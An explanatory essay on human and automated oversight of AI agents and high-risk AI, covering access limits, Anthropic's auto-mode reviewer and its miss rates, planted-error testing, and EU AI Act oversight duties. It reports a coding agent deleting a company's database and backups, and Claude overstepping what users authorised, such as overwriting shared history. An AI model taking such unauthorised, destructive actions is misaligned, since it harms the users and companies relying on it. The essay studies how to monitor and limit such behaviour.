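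The third view is that developers will make agents so reliable that nobody has to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. But they may underrate the benefits of partial progress. Suppose harmful requests fell from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, and reviewers became less attentive and caught only a tenth of them instead of half. At 1,000 requests a week, the number of harmful requests getting through would still fall from one a week to about one every five or six weeks. Overall safety can therefore improve even if supervision gets worse, although reviewers would miss most of the remaining mistakes.

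### Limiting what an agent can do

Restricting an agent's access works even when nobody is paying attention. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with all the backups on the same storage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single request to the cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage. An account that could not delete databases would have prevented the deletion, and backups that the agent could not reach would have limited the damage.

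Cases like these show what a limit could have prevented, but not how well limits work across many companies. Limits also take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Access limits also don't guard against harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, an agent with permission to email customers can send them the wrong prices.

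Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes that get past a limit. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface are irreversible. If that rate applied to the agent with 200 requests a day, a person asked to approve only irreversible actions would see one or two a day. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each action separately, without the rest of the task.

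A company can restore a deleted file, but some harm cannot be undone, such as strangers learning a published password. Even a reversible mistake can do harm until somebody notices it. The program that ignored refunds would be easy to correct, but it might overcharge customers for months first.

### Asking people less often

An agent can also ask for approval only when the risk is high. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

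| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approves safe actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The model forwarded all seven unrequested actions to every participant, but the participants approved 46% of them, compared with 40% when every action needed their approval. Having fewer requests did not make them stricter. However, 18 requests are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not refute the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which is about much longer days.

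The rules did worse because people avoided committing to "allow" or "never". Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

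Programmers want fewer interruptions. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in with an agent at important milestones. Their most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review, and checking in at milestones would not necessarily solve that problem.

A person can also approve the agent's plan before the agent starts work. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions. They may read plans more closely because a plan shows its purpose, which is hard to see from a single command. But plans may also need changes more often, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people catch more dangerous steps by reviewing plans. Approving a plan doesn't stop the agent from departing from it later. If the plan is exact enough, a program could check each action against it.

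*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes systems that let people do more than approve or reject an agent's actions. One of Amazon's agent services, for example, lets a person change the details of a proposed action before it runs. If an agent were about to email the right message to the wrong list, the person could correct the list, but only if they noticed the mistake.

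### Automated reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual users and teams. A separate model reviews each action that could do serious damage. If it blocks one, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only six commands that the model would have allowed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

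Real mistakes are harder to catch than clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its users wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

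The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve. This makes the reviewer somewhat more independent of the agent, but both models come from Anthropic and may share blind spots. In a test by the safety company Apollo Research using artificial attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

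Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had selected for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has an interest in all these results, but it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on the reviewer alone.

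### Samples, planted errors and rotation

A company can have people review a random sample of actions afterwards. This takes little time and can reveal recurring problems, but it comes too late to stop an action and is likely to miss rare harm. If 1 action in 500 is harmful, a sample of 100 has only about an 18% chance of containing any harmful actions.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, as airports do with luggage screeners. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be done with agents, since testers saw a dangerous command that never ran. The method measures reviewers' attention directly, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff performance.

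They also suggest breaks and rotation, but cite no trial of either with people who supervise agents. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the benefit for attention may be small. Even if rotation kept every reviewer as alert as the testers were early in a session, reviewers would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands. A replacement reviewer also starts with less situation awareness. Rotation may be more useful for preserving skill. A programmer who alternates between supervising an agent and writing code by hand gets the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

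## What does the law ask of human overseers, and can they do it?

A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests mostly endangers their own work, but a loan officer who stops checking an AI system's advice harms applicants, who did not choose the system and never see its advice. The European Union's AI Act therefore requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are standalone programs, such as those that help hire staff, assess credit or support the police. Others are safety components of regulated products, including medical devices and elevators.

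### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires them to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

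- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have to warn recruiters that it misjudges people with career breaks, explain what a score means, and let them interview someone it ranked last. The words "safe state" matter more for moving machines than for this software, which is easy to stop, because stopping a moving machine can itself be dangerous.

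A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows them to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The second check may add less protection than it seems to, because two people looking at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake.

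EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the protection where people need it most.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties the Act gives to deployers, the organisations that use a system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also tell employees before using such a system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

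Oversight is one of several protections in the Act, and it is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and data quality (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

The law sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch or how much time they should have for each case. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. She writes that some companies now pay former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

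### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

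Older systems may be exempt for longer. The transitional rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, apply the Act to most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private employer that buys a hiring program in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore use it for years without these oversight duties.

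### Aviation, medicine and weapons

Some regulators have more specific rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) grades AI by how much it leaves to the user. At Level 0 it analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

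EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That question would have been useful for the 737 MAX, whose safety analysis relied on pilots reacting very quickly.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) made a non-binding proposal to extend its guidance to Level 3, where the user may be far away or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay about the proposal, one option is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring. Such a system could work much like the guards that take over from an aircraft's main controller, and boredom would not impair its monitoring. But Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings, so somebody would probably still have to supervise the monitoring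 system.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on them. It must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images. The Food and Drug Administration used to expect such software to offer a list of options, but in January 2026 it relaxed its guidance to allow a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

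That change is defensible, since lists did not help doctors in the sepsis and radiology experiments. The exemption itself is harder to defend, because it replaces an outside check with one that often fails. It relies on doctors to review the reasoning, and doing so did not help the radiologists reject wrong diagnoses.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise this judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing and trained operators, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

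This is mostly control over goals, and it comes close to the philosophers' tracing condition. It suits a gun that has to shoot down a missile within seconds. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the directive is the department's own policy, which it can change without a vote in Congress. The aviation guidance is the most useful of the three, because under it the regulator asks directly whether the person can do the job.

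### Four conditions for effective oversight

To answer that question, a regulator needs to know what makes oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions, based on the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Example of a failure | Closest requirement in Article 14 |
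|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | A way to change what happens | A stop button that doesn't work | Overriding and stopping |
| Access to the relevant facts | Enough knowledge of the system, the situation and the remedies | A warning that leaves only seconds to understand it | Understanding and interpreting |
| Self-control | The ability to make a decision and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | A job so dull that anyone's mind would wander | Awareness of automation bias, in part |
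| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A racist who overrides a university's admissions software | None |

In their account, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and one who lacks any of them is not. This helps explain why the moral crumple zone is unfair. People seem to feel this themselves. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

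The account also shows a gap in Article 14, which covers understanding a system's output but does not mention its input. In the kidney calculation, the misread weight was easy to spot among the inputs but almost impossible to spot in the result.

The larger gap concerns intentions. The Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply, but an overseer's motives depend on the job. If a recruiter has to write a report every time she overrules the software, she may think harder about each case, or she may let mistakes pass to avoid the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues also warn about conflicting roles, as when a manager who has to find the best candidates is also responsible for preventing unfair hiring. Designers can't screen out bad intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

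The conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they are less useful for predicting whether it will work. An overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is sufficient, arguing that it has to vary with the setting. That is reasonable, but it means somebody still has to measure how overseers perform.

### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

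The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large test of this in hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The test began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who served as the applicants. They added up as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game in which someone lent them money and they chose how much to return.

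The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced their accuracy from about 92% to 85% in lending and by nearly as much in hiring.

1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the person they chose did well. A third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

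| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic model, which favoured men and Germans | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Their own preferences influenced their choices to about the same degree in all three groups.

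They often overruled the software. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet the generic model still shifted their choices towards men. A company could therefore cite thousands of overruled recommendations as proof of active oversight while the discrimination continued. Some official guidance mistakenly treats frequent disagreement with a system as a sign of meaningful human review.

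The experiment was artificial, since the work was adding up sums rather than a real job, and nobody's career was at stake. It also tested people whose main aim was to choose well, and whose pay depended on it, rather than people whose task was to prevent discrimination. In terms of the four conditions, they had the power to intervene and knew about the risk, but had little reason to act on it. This explanation fits interviews with 13 of them, who saw themselves as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A dedicated reviewer with clear instructions might do better, but many companies will probably give the job to the recruiters and loan officers who make the decisions.

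### Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks results like these should change the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

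Green first objects that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. A company can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London believed a face-recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. When American judges overruled software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant, they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

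Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As he points out, the score has no purpose if it must not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, telling judges to be careful is not enough of a safeguard.

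Oversight also shifts blame onto the human overseer. After a false face-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time, and people well above the detective had decided to use it. EDPS (2025) warns against adding a person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

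Green would make a public agency justify a system before using it, in two stages:

1. The agency publishes a report showing that the system is suitable and that the planned oversight works. Some uses would be banned outright, and he includes police face recognition. For others, the agency considers how trustworthy the software is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. If people and software will decide together, it tests the combination in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who will do the work.
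2. The public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The case for requiring evidence first is strong, and the requirement puts the burden on the agency that chose the system. The public vote is less certain to help, because a council can approve a popular system that treats a minority badly. Green's reading of the evidence is also rather bleak. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors, and the breast-screening programmes show that people and software can do well together in a carefully designed arrangement.

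### What oversight duties are good for

A legal duty of oversight can have value even where people catch few errors, partly because it gives those affected someone to appeal to. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and many similar laws let people ask for a human review. Green rightly objects that this puts the work on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right to a review. But handling an appeal is much easier than monitoring a stream of decisions, because the applicant points to the error and may bring new evidence, for example that the bank has confused her with someone of the same name.

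The AI Act also matters for accountability because it puts its duties on companies rather than on the individual reviewer. If a bank gives its reviewer 30 seconds per case, a regulator can argue that the bank has failed to provide "the necessary support". Used this way, the law would help keep reviewers from becoming a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If regulators check only whether a reviewer was present, the law will make such blame more likely.

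People can also handle cases that no rule foresaw. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A program trained on people with monthly salaries may rate a fisherman as a bad risk because his income disappears every winter, but a loan officer can ask him about it. This also complicates Green's proposal, because an agency cannot easily test how well people handle situations nobody has thought of. Oversight might fail his test on common errors and still be useful in rare cases.

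Human oversight may also have value apart from catching errors. *Better together* notes that scholars often see oversight as a way to protect people's autonomy, whereas the AI Act describes its purpose as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone might reasonably want a human to consider their case even if a machine would be equally accurate, but this argument for oversight also fails if the human only clicks "approve".

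### What a regulator could test

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee systems effectively, but it does not explicitly require anyone to show that people do so. The opinion piece *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, called for such a requirement while the law was still a proposal.

The company tests the system alone, the overseers alone, and both together on the same cases, for which the correct answers are known. If the combination makes more harmful errors than the system alone, the company cannot count oversight as a safeguard against those errors.

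The company tests overseers by planting errors among the system's outputs, much as airports test luggage screeners, and also records how many correct outputs they overrule. It needs to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. Suppose the regulator requires overseers to catch at least 70%. If they catch 45 out of 60, or 75%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 84%, so the test doesn't show that they meet the requirement. If they catch 450 out of 600, the range is about 71% to 78%, and the company passes. The test should include many overseers, since one very careful person could otherwise produce most of the successes.

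To test for discrimination, the company submits matched pairs of applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's gender. Suppose the software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with otherwise identical applications. Reviewers then overrule 20 decisions, adding five men and five women to the shortlist and removing five of each. The shortlist still has ten more men than women. The regulator should look at the gap after the review and ignore the number of decisions overruled.

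For a machine that can injure someone, the test should measure how long an overseer who isn't expecting a problem takes to bring the machine to a safe state, and compare the slower results with the time available.

The regulator should check how many cases overseers handle in an hour, what their bonuses depend on, and what happens to those who often overrule the system. These checks cover overseers' intentions, the condition that Article 14 leaves out.

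A small employer could not afford to run a test with 600 planted errors. The provider could run it once, with staff from several customers, and repeat it whenever the system changes substantially. Each employer would then have to show that its own overseers work under similar conditions. If recruiters had three minutes per application in the test but have 30 seconds at work, the result does not apply to them.
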